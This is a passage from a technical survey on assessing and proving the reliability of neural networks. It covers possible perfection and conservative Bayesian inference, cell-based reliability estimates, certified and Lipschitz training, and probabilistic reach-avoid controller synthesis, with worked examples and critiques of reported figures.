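Reliability engineers have a concept called possible perfection that uses such degrees of belief. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, trace it to the assessment of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B in the early 1990s. The station's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it had no faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly argue that its design had no faults.

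A system is perfect in this sense if it never suffers a critical failure, however long it operates. It may still deviate from its detailed requirements in harmless ways. Nobody can be certain of perfection, but an assessor can assign it a probability.

That probability is useful when two systems protect the same plant and either one can shut it down. If each of two ordinary systems fails on one demand in 1,000, it would be wrong to conclude that both fail on one in a million, because a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other. But whether the backup is imperfect is a fact about the backup as a whole and does not vary from demand to demand. Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. The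 probability that both fail is then at most

p_A × p_B.

With p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, the bound is 0.00001. The assessor does not know these probabilities exactly, and a misunderstood safety requirement could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance for common causes. They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value, which doubles the bound here.

A probability of perfection also limits the risk over a whole lifetime. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that will face 10,000 demands. An assessor could be 90% sure that it will never fail by showing that it fails on at most one demand in 100,000, or by being 90% sure that it has no faults. The claim about faults remains valid if some demands become more frequent, as long as the range of demands and the required responses stay the same. A violation probability has to be recalculated for every new distribution.

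### Assuming the worst prior

An assessor may be able to defend a probability θ that the system is perfect, but not a full prior distribution for the case where it isn't. Conservative Bayesian inference computes the worst posterior over all priors consistent with what the assessor can defend.

Strigini and Povyakalo proved that, if θ is the only such statement, the worst prior puts all the remaining belief on a single failure probability q. After n clean demands, the probability of surviving t more is then

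(θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵗ) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ).

If q is 0, the system never fails. If q is 1, it fails on every demand, so a single success leaves perfection as the only possibility. The formula equals 1 at both extremes, so the worst q lies between them. It is small enough that the system could have passed the test by luck, but large enough that it could fail later. For θ = 0.5 and 6,905 demands in both the past and the future, the worst q is about 0.00013, close to the 0.0001 in the earlier example.

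For a long test, the formula gives the following lower bounds on the probability of no failure.

| Prior probability of perfection | Future as long as the clean past | Ten times as long | Unlimited future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 93% | 90% |

Suppose, for instance, that an assessor gives a safety function in a car model an even chance of being perfect, and the whole fleet then drives for a year without a failure of that function. The probability of another year without a failure is at least 83%. But the guaranteed probability that the function will never fail stays at 50%, because if the function is imperfect, its failure probability q could be so small that a year of driving had almost no chance of revealing it.

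The worst prior depends on the question. A prior with q = 1 leads to complete confidence after one clean demand, even though it sounds very pessimistic. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore warn against using a posterior that is worst for one claim as a cautious answer to another.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a more general problem, in which the assessor divides the possible values of p into intervals and states a probability for each, and the test may include failures. It proves that the worst prior puts all of each interval's probability on a single value, and it gives equations for finding these values.

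They then measured how much of a reliability claim can come from the shape of the prior. The claim was that the next 46 demands have about a 99% chance of all succeeding. One assessor used the full uniform prior. The other kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals, with boundaries at 0.000001 and 0.0001, and assumed the worst case within each interval. The table gives the total number of demands each assessor needs, including failures.

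| Failures in the test | Full uniform prior | Worst prior with the same three probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 |

If no failures occur, the cautious assessor needs ten times as many demands. Most of the apparent strength of the first assessor's conclusion therefore came from assuming, without evidence, that belief is spread evenly within each interval.

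A failure also weakens the guarantee more under the worst prior. It rules out perfection, so the guarantee then depends on what the assessor can defend about imperfect systems. An assessor who has defended only a probability of perfection is left with no guarantee. If the second boundary in this example were 0.0003 instead of 0.0001, a single failure would limit the guarantee to 98.6%, and no number of later successes could raise it to 99%.

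Developers usually repair software after it fails. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright, who recommend that assessors keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. This is more cautious than starting with an empty record. For a neural network it may not be cautious enough, because retraining can introduce new errors on inputs that the old network handled correctly.

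These results assume that demands are independent. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the conclusions considerably. They also acknowledge that claims of very high reliability depend strongly on the stated prior beliefs, even under conservative inference.

### Turning robustness proofs into a prior

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose deriving defensible statements about a neural network from robustness verification. In their illustration, the network takes a single number as input. A verifier proves that the network's decision is constant within some distance of each labelled example, and these intervals cover part of the input line. If the network is right about the examples, and the true label does not change within an interval, errors can occur only outside the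 intervals. The probability of an error is then at most ε, the probability that an input from the operational profile (the distribution of inputs that the system meets in use) falls outside the intervals.

The verifier may have bugs, however, and a neighbouring input may have a different true label. The assessor expresses these doubts as a probability 1 − θ, which gives the prior statement

P[p ≤ ε] = θ.

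Conservative inference then combines this statement with data from operation. Suppose ε = 0.0001 and θ = 0.9. Before any operation, the guaranteed probability of no error in the next 1,000 inputs is 0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 81%. After 10,000 inputs without an error, this guarantee rises to 90.1%. It can never exceed 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90.5%, because the prior statement allows p to be exactly 0.0001. To exceed this limit, the assessor needs a further statement, such as a probability that p is zero.

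Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers should aim for an adapted version of possible perfection. They divide a network's error into three parts. The first arises because training does not find the best weights, and the second because the architecture cannot represent the best classifier. The third remains even for the best possible classifier, for instance because people disagree about the right label. They count a network as perfect if the first two parts are zero.

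In this version, a probability of perfection no longer limits the risk over a lifetime, which was the main advantage of the original concept. If the remaining error rate is one in 1,000, a "perfect" network has only about a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000 inputs without an error.

The method also needs verified regions that cover most of the operational profile. This is feasible for a network with one input, but small balls around known photographs contain almost none of the images a camera will record.

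### Adding up reliability cell by cell

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, turned the idea into a procedure for estimating p. They divide the input space into small cells and compute

p = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ,

where wᵢ is the probability that an input in operation falls into cell i, and uᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from that cell. Suppose there are three cells with weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and error probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.2. Then p = 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125. The plain average of the three error probabilities would be 0.07, because it counts the rarely used third cell as heavily as the others.

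The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that, so that each cell should have only one true label.
2. Estimate the weights by smoothing the distribution of the collected data.
3. Draw random points in each cell and count how many the network misclassifies.
4. Add up the weighted results, and combine the uncertainties of the individual estimates into an upper limit on p.

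Most cells contain no labelled data, and for these the procedure takes the network's most frequent answer as the true label. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the procedure records no errors there. It also assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed within a cell, that the data represent the operational profile, and that the estimates for different cells are independent.

The first test used points in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. Such a grid is infeasible for images, so the researchers trained a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers and divided this smaller space into cells. They examined only the most heavily weighted cells and measured errors on slightly altered images from each.

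| Data | Error on test set | Unweighted average over cells | Estimated p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The weights make a large difference for the digits and almost none for the photographs.

If the data represent the operational profile, the test error is itself a direct estimate of p, yet in the first row it is almost four times the cell-based estimate. On a second set of points, the test error was 8.0% and the cell-based estimate 0.83%. One possible cause of the discrepancy is the smoothing in step 2. Its width in the first example was 0.2, fifty times the width of a cell. Smoothing this wide may have moved much of the weight away from the class boundary, where most errors occur. Another possible cause is the treatment of cells without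 labelled data.

The upper limit for the first example is also doubtful. The paper reports 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The paper's formula gives this limit only if the number it lists as a variance is actually a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit should be about 0.88%.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They examine a random sample of small regions around images, rather than only the most heavily weighted cells, and calculate a weighted average. They also note that a formal verifier could replace the random points within a region. Any part of the region without a proof would then count as an error.

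Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects such as pipes and gas tanks, and to a real ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Training on adversarial examples lowered the estimated p for the digits, the photographs and the underwater vehicle. On the ground vehicle, it reduced a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they conclude that such a large loss can make a system less reliable overall. A robustness score alone would not have shown this loss, because it does not measure how often the network is wrong about unaltered images.

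An assessor can use an upper limit from this method as a prior statement for conservative inference, but should first lower its confidence level to account for any doubt about the method's assumptions. If the limit has 97.5% confidence and the assessor is 80% sure of the assumptions, the assessor can defend a θ of at most about 0.78. Treating the 97.5% as a degree of belief also needs its own justification.

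### Is perfection believable for a learned model?

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider it unlikely that any machine learning model for a real-world task is perfect, or even possibly perfect. They reason that engineers can design conventional software to a specification and check it against that, whereas a learned model has no complete specification and its failures are easy to find. Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang, who co-wrote the paper, had also helped write the 2020 framework that made possible perfection the goal.

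For a whole task such as recognising photographs, the objection is convincing. One confirmed critical failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero, and a classifier with a test error of 8.5% has already made many errors. The probability would be tiny even before any testing. With a prior of one in a million, a "verified" report from the tool described above would raise it only to about one in 11,000.

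However, perfection can refer to only part of the task. Littlewood and Rushby's definition covers only critical failures, and an assessor can restrict it to one precise property. For example, one of the ACAS Xu properties forbids a particular advisory throughout a defined set of encounters. A network can give poor advice in many other situations and still never violate this property.

About 66% of the properties that Webb and colleagues used for their car-collision network were true. For a new property from a similar collection, a reasonable prior would therefore be 0.66, and one "verified" report would raise it to 0.994. The objection that failures are easy to find does not apply to true properties, because they have no violations to find.

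The narrower claim is useful only if the property covers failures that matter. The inputs of ACAS Xu have a clear physical meaning, so a property can describe every encounter of a certain type, and the aircraft's computer can check whether the current encounter is of that type. A robustness proof for a stored photograph may be just as credible, but the next camera image will almost never lie in the perturbation ball around that photograph, so the proof adds very little to the assessor's confidence in the next decision.

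Bensalem and colleagues instead propose a runtime monitor, a program that checks the network's decisions as it runs and warns when one may be wrong. The monitor groups the network's internal activations from past decisions into boxes and records whether those decisions were correct. It accepts a new decision if its activations fall into a box of correct decisions, and rejects it if they fall into a box of wrong ones.

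This requires no formal specification, but each box needs enough data. If a box contains 100 independent past decisions, all correct, the zero-failure rule lets us conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 3%, but only for future inputs from the same distribution. Bensalem and colleagues leave it to future work to combine the guarantees for individual boxes into one for the whole system. They also point out that a monitor can achieve perfect safety by rejecting every input, so a safety figure for a monitored network means little unless it is reported with the share of inputs the monitor accepts.

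## Training networks so that they can be proved correct

A network can withstand strong attacks and still be practically impossible to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples. When every value of an image could change by up to 8/255, a standard set of attacks left 41.6% of the network's answers correct, but a branch-and-bound verifier could not prove robustness for any of 500 test images. De Palma trained a second network with verification in mind. The attacks left 36.8% of its answers correct, and the verifier proved that 35.8% would stay correct under any change of that size.

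Provably correct synthesis means building a network together with a proof that it meets its specification. Certified training minimises a loss computed from a verifier's bounds, and a verifier then checks the trained network. Lipschitz networks have layers that limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, so a bound on that change holds by design. During training, weight projection keeps the weights within a set that an earlier calculation proved safe. Counterexample-guided training alternates between training the network and running a verifier to find inputs on which it fails. Repair corrects such failures in a finished network.

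### The interval-bound loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts the correct label. Ideally, training for robustness would minimise the largest loss in the perturbation ball. Computing this maximum is as hard as verification. An attack finds a lower bound on it, and bound propagation gives an upper bound.

With interval arithmetic, the program keeps a midpoint c and a half-width h for every value in the network. A linear layer turns them into

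c′ = Wc + b and h′ = |W|h,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval. At the output, this gives a lower limit m on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus its rival's. With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), so the interval-bound loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)).

Suppose the margin is 2 for the unaltered image, an attack reduces it to 0.5, and interval arithmetic guarantees only that it is at least −1. The corresponding losses are 0.13, 0.47 and 1.31, so the true worst-case loss lies between 0.47 and 1.31. Certified training reduces the upper bound of 1.31. Once that bound falls below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the guaranteed margin is positive, which proves that the network is robust at this image.

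The half-widths can grow very quickly from layer to layer early in training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the usual remedies, which are to start training with small weights and a small radius, then gradually enlarge the radius while shifting from the ordinary loss to the interval-bound loss.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

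Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds than the other common methods, yet networks trained with it usually do best. De Palma attributes this to smoothness, since gradient descent needs a loss that changes gradually with the weights, and tighter bounds can change abruptly.

Suppose the input x of the earlier function f(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x) now lies between −1 and u, where u depends on the weights of a previous layer. A common rule for linear bounds places a line under relu(x) with slope 0 if u is below 1 and slope 1 if u is above 1. As u passes 1, the upper limit on f drops suddenly from 2 to 1, and the gradient does not reflect this drop. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of u + 1, which changes gradually.

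Loose bounds are not better in themselves. De Palma cites evidence that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more functions, and tries to make tighter bounds easier to optimise. Training with interval bounds alone also greatly lowers ordinary accuracy, because the network has to keep even these loose bounds narrow.

Newer methods therefore combine attacks and bounds. MTL-IBP minimises α times the interval-bound loss plus 1 − α times the attack's loss. With α = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.56. SABR propagates intervals only from a small box around the input that the attack found. These mixed losses can be lower than the true worst case, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust, and a stronger verifier is used after training to prove it.

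### Accuracy at a pixel change of 8/255

The table gives recent results for CIFAR-10 when each input value may change by up to 8/255. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also trains the network to imitate the internal activations of an adversarially trained one. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), likewise transfers knowledge from another network.

| Method | Source | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
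| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval-bound loss | Kaulen and colleagues | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* | 53.69% | 35.84% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy, but it leads the plain interval-bound loss by only 0.49 percentage points, and Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as noise between training runs. They conclude that progress at this radius has stalled, and that much of the apparent advantage of newer methods came from poor tuning of the older ones. De Palma notes that Lipschitz networks do better than these methods on this benchmark, and names SortNet as the best Lipschitz network.

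Even a perfect verifier could add at most 1.4 points to CC-Dist's certified accuracy, because attacks left only 36.4% of its answers correct. At 2/255, it could add up to 6.2 points, because CC-Dist's certified accuracy is 64.4% and attacks left 70.6% of its answers correct. Its ordinary accuracy at 2/255 is 81.6%.

Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they chose the settings using separate images, the results were almost always worse. Each proof remains valid, but the percentages are too optimistic for new images.

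### Limiting every layer

For straight-line distance, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its matrix W can stretch any vector. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network, so 20 layers that can each double a distance give a bound of about a million, which is too large to be useful. If no layer can stretch any distance, the constant of the whole network is at most 1.

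The top score's lead over the runner-up then shrinks by at most √2 per unit of distance, so the certified radius is the lead divided by √2. With scores of 1.5 and 0.8, the radius is 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.49. Brau and colleagues stress that a network can satisfy the constraint and still have tiny leads, so its training loss must also reward large leads.

There are several ways to make a layer's weight matrix W orthogonal, so that it preserves all distances. A penalty in the loss can push W towards an orthogonal matrix, but only gets it close. A formula can instead compute W from unconstrained parameters. For example, exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. In two dimensions it is a rotation, and training changes only the angle. LipNeXt uses an optimiser that keeps W orthogonal at every step. When Hu and colleagues scaled LipNeXt up further with extra generated training images, its ordinary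 accuracy kept rising but its certified accuracy fell.

A bound for one distance measure may give little protection under another. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 81.6% ordinary accuracy and 70.6% certified accuracy at a straight-line distance of 36/255. Changing each of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255 moves it twelve times as far, and the network's accuracy under attacks of this size was 21.0%.

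Lipschitz design also excludes the standard transformer, because attention multiplies the input by itself and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. Substitutes for attention exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Projecting the weights into a safe set

Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, guarantee safety for a controller by restricting its weights. Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, it computes a command u = Kx + b within each region of states x. Their method has four steps:

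1. Divide the states into cells and the possible values of K and b into sets.
2. For each cell and each set, use a model of the system to bound where it can be one step later.
3. Rule out every set that can lead to an obstacle, or to a cell that has no safe set.
4. Train a network for each remaining cell, project its weights so that K and b stay in a permitted set, and combine the networks.

Suppose a cart at position x moves to x + u, and an obstacle occupies all positions beyond 10. For the cell from 8 to 9, take K = 0, so that u = b. Values of b between 0 and 1 lead to positions between 8 and 10, while values between 1 and 2 can lead to 11, so the method permits only the first set. If fitting the training data moves b to 1.3, the projection returns it to 1. The cell from 9 to 10 also needs a permitted set, such as values of b between −1 and 0.

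The finished controller avoids the obstacles from every state in the remaining cells if the model is right. (Random environments require a different kind of certificate.) The projection cannot ensure that the system reaches its goal. Sun and Shoukry use the same cells to find promising sets of K and b, but reaching the goal also depends on the training, so they verify the result and retrain individual local networks if necessary.

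### Learning from counterexamples

Developers can use the same loop of training and verification for other specifications. The verifier searches for an input that violates the specification. If it finds one, the developers add it to the training data with an acceptable output and train again. They stop when the verifier proves that the network satisfies the specification. This may never happen, because each round of training can create new violations elsewhere.

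Repeating this loop does not weaken the final result the way reusing a random test set would, because a sound verifier covers every input in the specification each time.

Repair changes a trained network as little as possible. If only the last layer's weights can change, the output at a given input is a linear function of those weights, so linear programming can find the smallest correction for a list of counterexamples. Suppose the last layer has weights 1 and −3, and the specification requires an output of at least 0. At a counterexample with hidden values 2 and 1, the output is −1. Raising the first weight to 1.5 corrects it to 0. The same change raises the output at another input, with hidden values 4 and 1, from 1 to 3. Because a repair can change the output at any input, the whole specification must be verified again.

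### A ceiling from ambiguous labels

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Suppose class A covers the numbers from 0 to 1 evenly and class B those from 1 to 2. A classifier that switches at 1 is always right. But every input between 0.9 and 1.1 is within 0.1 of inputs that get the other answer, so with a robustness radius of 0.1, at most 90% of inputs can be both correct and robust. If a gap of 0.2 separated the classes, robustness at this radius would not require any loss of accuracy.

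Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, extend this idea to overlapping classes. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is above zero when the same input can have different labels. They spread the probability of each input evenly over its perturbation ball and prove that this blurring cannot reduce the Bayes error. To find an upper bound on certified accuracy, they take the best classifier for the blurred distribution, count every input near its decision boundary as an error, and add the error from ambiguous labels elsewhere. For CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, the upper bound is 67.49%, compared with about 64.5% for the best recent networks trained with interval bounds.

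Zhang and Sun argue that real classes can be close enough for this to matter because photographs lose information, though they acknowledge the view that the classes are well separated. They report that human annotators disagreed on the labels of over a third of CIFAR-10 images.

The figure of 67.49% is nevertheless doubtful. Calculating it requires the probability density of each class in 3,072 dimensions, which Zhang and Sun can only estimate from sample images. A classifier can also exceed the ceiling their formula gives. Suppose 90% of inputs belong to class A and are spread evenly from 0 to 10, while the other 10% all lie at 5 and belong to class B. With a radius of 0.5, a classifier that always returns A is correct and robust on 90% of inputs. The formula gives a ceiling of 72%, because B outweighs A around 5 after blurring, and the formula therefore includes a decision boundary on each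 side of that region.

De Palma's results also suggest that the ceiling is too low. At 2/255, an adversarially trained network still classified 73.3% of the images correctly under attack. Unless the attacks missed adversarial examples for about 6% of the images, that network exceeds the ceiling, although the verifier could prove very little about it.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that allowing some failures raises the limit. In the example with two adjacent classes, if the noise is uniform within 0.1 and 10% of noisy copies may be wrong, an input needs to be only 0.08 from the boundary, and the limit rises from 90% to 92%.

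### Training for a low violation probability

In 2022, Robey and colleagues proposed training for probabilistic robustness with the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst noisy copies of an image, where the share counted as worst is chosen in advance. If five copies have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 4.3, the average over the worst 40% is 2.3, compared with an overall average of 1 and a maximum of 4.3. A misclassified copy has a loss of at least ln 2, so if the average over the worst 1% is below ln 2, the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of copies. This bound requires the exact average under the noise distribution around one image, but training only estimates that average from a few copies of each training image.

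Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive their objective from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. The bound contains constants that nobody can compute, but they cancel, which leaves

P[error under noise] ≤ (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss of any misclassified copy).

Since the denominator is at least ln 2, an average loss of 0.07 means the error rate is at most about 10%. Limiting the error rate to 1 in 10,000 would require an average loss below 0.00007.

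The method trains on altered images, generated by a random walk that favours high losses and closeness to the original, and gives extreme cases less weight. Minimising this bound directly would instead mean training on noisy images. The table compares the method with two other kinds of training for one CIFAR-10 network. The noise columns give the average probability that noise does not cause an error.

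| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Smaller noise (0.1) | Larger noise (0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0% | 49.8% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| Probabilistic adversarial | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |

Under the larger noise, the new method reduces the error rate from 23.0% to 19.4%, but it loses 13 points of accuracy under attack. It is unclear how much the weighting contributes. Zhang and colleagues report that removing it lowered a CIFAR-100 network's robustness to the larger noise from 67.1% to 64.0%. But in their example setting, a copy with a loss of 5 still gets 99.5% of the weight of one with no loss. Variation between training runs could explain part of that drop.

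These percentages are estimates, and even at 95.5%, about one noisy copy in 22 causes an error. To get a guarantee, developers have to fix the weights, then either prove a bound on the violation probability or test enough fresh noisy copies to reach the confidence they want.

### What the author of the specification must still decide

A trained network can satisfy a specification in ways its author did not intend. A network that labels every image "cat" is provably robust at any radius, and a cart that never moves avoids every obstacle. In both cases, a person had to add a requirement to rule out the unwanted solution. Certified training includes the correct labels in its loss, and Sun and Shoukry add a goal for the cart.

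For an image classifier, whoever writes the specification chooses the distance measure, the radius and the labels. If the radius is so large that the ball around a training image contains images people would label differently, certified training teaches the network to mislabel some of them. For a controller, the writer also supplies the model of motion and the list of obstacles, and a synthesis method cannot account for an obstacle missing from that list.

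Training on a specification also makes the proof weaker evidence of how the network behaves in other situations. A collision-avoidance network that satisfies a property its designers never used in training has probably learned something general about when to turn, whereas one trained until the property held may have learned to handle only the encounters that the property covers. Designers can keep some properties out of training and verify them only at the end.

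## Synthesising controllers with a proved probability of success

Sun and Shoukry's cart moves exactly as commanded, but gusts of wind can push a drone off its commanded path, so perhaps no controller can guarantee that the drone always lands safely. Its designers may still be able to build a controller and prove that it lands the drone safely with a probability of, say, at least 95%.

Let G be the set of goal states and S the set of safe states outside it. A controller, also called a policy, chooses an action u in each state x. Its reach-avoid probability with k steps left is the chance that the system enters G within k steps and stays in S until then. The task is to find a policy whose reach-avoid probability is at least a stated value.

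Write Vₖ(x) for the highest reach-avoid probability that any policy can achieve from x with k steps left. It is 1 if x is in G and 0 if x is unsafe. For every other state,

V₀(x) = 0 and Vₖ(x) = maxᵤ E[Vₖ₋₁(x′)],

where x′ is the random next state after action u, and E is the expected value. For a robot on a board with 100 squares, a computer can work through this recursion in an instant, and the maximising actions form the best policy. Positions and speeds are continuous, however, so there are infinitely many states. Researchers therefore compute lower bounds on the probability of success, or look for a function that limits the probability of failure directly.

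### Dividing the states into cells

Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, describe the environment by neural networks. For each action, a network predicts the next state, and Gaussian noise accounts for the prediction error. Their method replaces this continuous model with a finite one:

1. Divide the safe region into cells.
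2. For each cell and action, use bound propagation to enclose all the predictions that the network can make from that cell.
3. Compute the lowest and highest probability of landing in each of the other cells.
4. Find the strategy with the best guaranteed probability of success, assuming the least favourable probabilities within these limits.
5. In operation, look up the cell that contains the current state and take the action that the strategy assigns to it.

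As an example of step 3, suppose the state is a single number, the predictions from some cell lie between 1.4 and 1.6, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance of landing between 1 and 2 is highest for a prediction of 1.5, in the middle of that range, and lowest for 1.4 or 1.6, so it lies between 97.6% and 98.8%.

The cells, the actions and these limits form an interval Markov decision process. A hypothetical example has a single undecided cell and two actions.

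| Action | Reach the goal | Enter an unsafe state | Stay in the cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 60–80% | 5–15% | 10–30% |
| Slow | 30–50% | 0–2% | 50–70% |

In the least favourable case, "fast" has a 60% chance of succeeding, a 15% chance of failing and a 25% chance of staying in the cell. A system that repeats this action until it leaves the cell therefore succeeds with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.15) = 80%. For "slow", the corresponding probabilities are 30%, 2% and 68%, which gives 0.3/0.32 ≈ 94%. The best strategy is therefore to go slowly if there is no time limit, but to go fast if only one step is left, because that guarantees a 60% chance of success instead of 30%.

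The same calculation with the most favourable probabilities gives an upper bound. Adams and colleagues state a theorem that, for every starting state in the cell, the strategy's success probability in the original continuous model lies between the two bounds. If the gap is too wide, the program splits the cells that contribute most to it.

For a car with three state variables passing an obstacle, the calculation took 36 minutes on a laptop processor and ended with about 10,000 cells. A uniform grid with the same smallest cell size would have needed five times as many cells. The largest example had five state variables and networks with five layers of 100 neurons. After two hours, the program could show for a large part of the region that the strategy almost always or almost never succeeds, but its roughly 15,000 cells amounted to only about seven divisions per variable.

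A similar method can check an existing controller. The ACAS Xu properties restrict single advisories but do not establish how often aircraft that follow them would collide. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) addresses this question for networks that give vertical collision-avoidance advisories. A neural network verifier first determines which advisories the network could give in each cell of the state space. The method then computes an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, assuming the worst of these advisories at every step.

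The paper's example is a robot on a slippery floor. The robot moves in the chosen direction with probability 70% and in each of the other three with probability 10%. Suppose the bounds on the probability of falling into a pit are 0.10 after a move up, 0.01 after a move left or right, and 1 after a move down. Choosing "up" then has a bound of 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.01 + 1) = 0.172, and choosing "right" has a bound of 0.118. If the verifier finds that the network could choose either one somewhere in the cell, the cell's bound is the larger of the two, 0.172. Splitting the cell can lower the bound in the part where the network always chooses "right".

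Katz and colleagues report that the method gives meaningful guarantees for the aircraft networks. It improves on earlier analyses that marked a system as unsafe if it could reach a dangerous state, however improbably. Its main restriction is that each action can have only finitely many outcomes, so a continuous model of pilot behaviour or wind has to be reduced to a few representative cases.

### Allowing for uncertainty about the dynamics

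Adams and colleagues treat the trained networks as the true dynamics, although other networks might fit the data just as well. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) instead describes the environment with a Bayesian neural network. It computes lower bounds on the probability of success backwards in time, starting with 1 for goal cells and 0 for all others. For each further step, cell and action, the program tries boxes of weights, as in the method for the robustness probability. It keeps a box if every state reachable from the cell in one step, for any weights in the box and any noise up to a fixed limit, already has a bound of at least some value v. To get the new bound, it multiplies v by the posterior probability of the kept boxes and by the probability that the noise stays within its limit.

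Suppose v is 0.95, the kept boxes hold 90% of the posterior, and the noise stays within its limit with probability 0.96. The new bound is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.96 ≈ 0.82. To synthesise a policy, the program tries 100 actions in each cell and keeps the one with the highest bound.

The test system was a point mass that had to steer around obstacles, with two position and two velocity variables. Wicker and colleagues compared the synthesised policy with one that an ordinary learning method found by maximising a reward.

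| Obstacles | Average lower bound: learned policy | Average lower bound: synthesised policy | Simulated success: learned policy | Simulated success: synthesised policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.212 | 0.789 | 78.9% | 94% |
| Three | 0.192 | 0.597 | 80.5% | 94% |
| Five, in a zigzag | 0.189 | 0.710 | 81.5% | 100% |

In the zigzag, the share of cells with a bound above zero rose from 19% to 91%. Synthesis for 50 time steps took eight hours on 90 processor cores.

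The average bounds look too high for the method as the paper describes it. The noise limit holds with probability 0.99 for each state variable, so with four variables every step multiplies the bound by at most 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96. A cell ten steps from the goal can therefore have a bound of at most 0.67. But with one obstacle, the synthesised policy has an average bound of 0.98 over the cells whose bound is above zero. That would require about 40% of these cells to lie in the goal and all the others to reach it in a single step. Perhaps the program left out the noise factor. If the program allowed for noise of 3.9 standard deviations instead of 2.6, the probability per variable would be 0.9999, and the factor would lower the bound by only 2% over 50 steps.

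Like the robustness probability, the bounds depend on the approximate posterior. With one obstacle, variational inference produced a posterior with five to ten times less uncertainty than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and the learned policy's average bound was 0.399 rather than 0.212. Variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, which may partly explain the higher bound.

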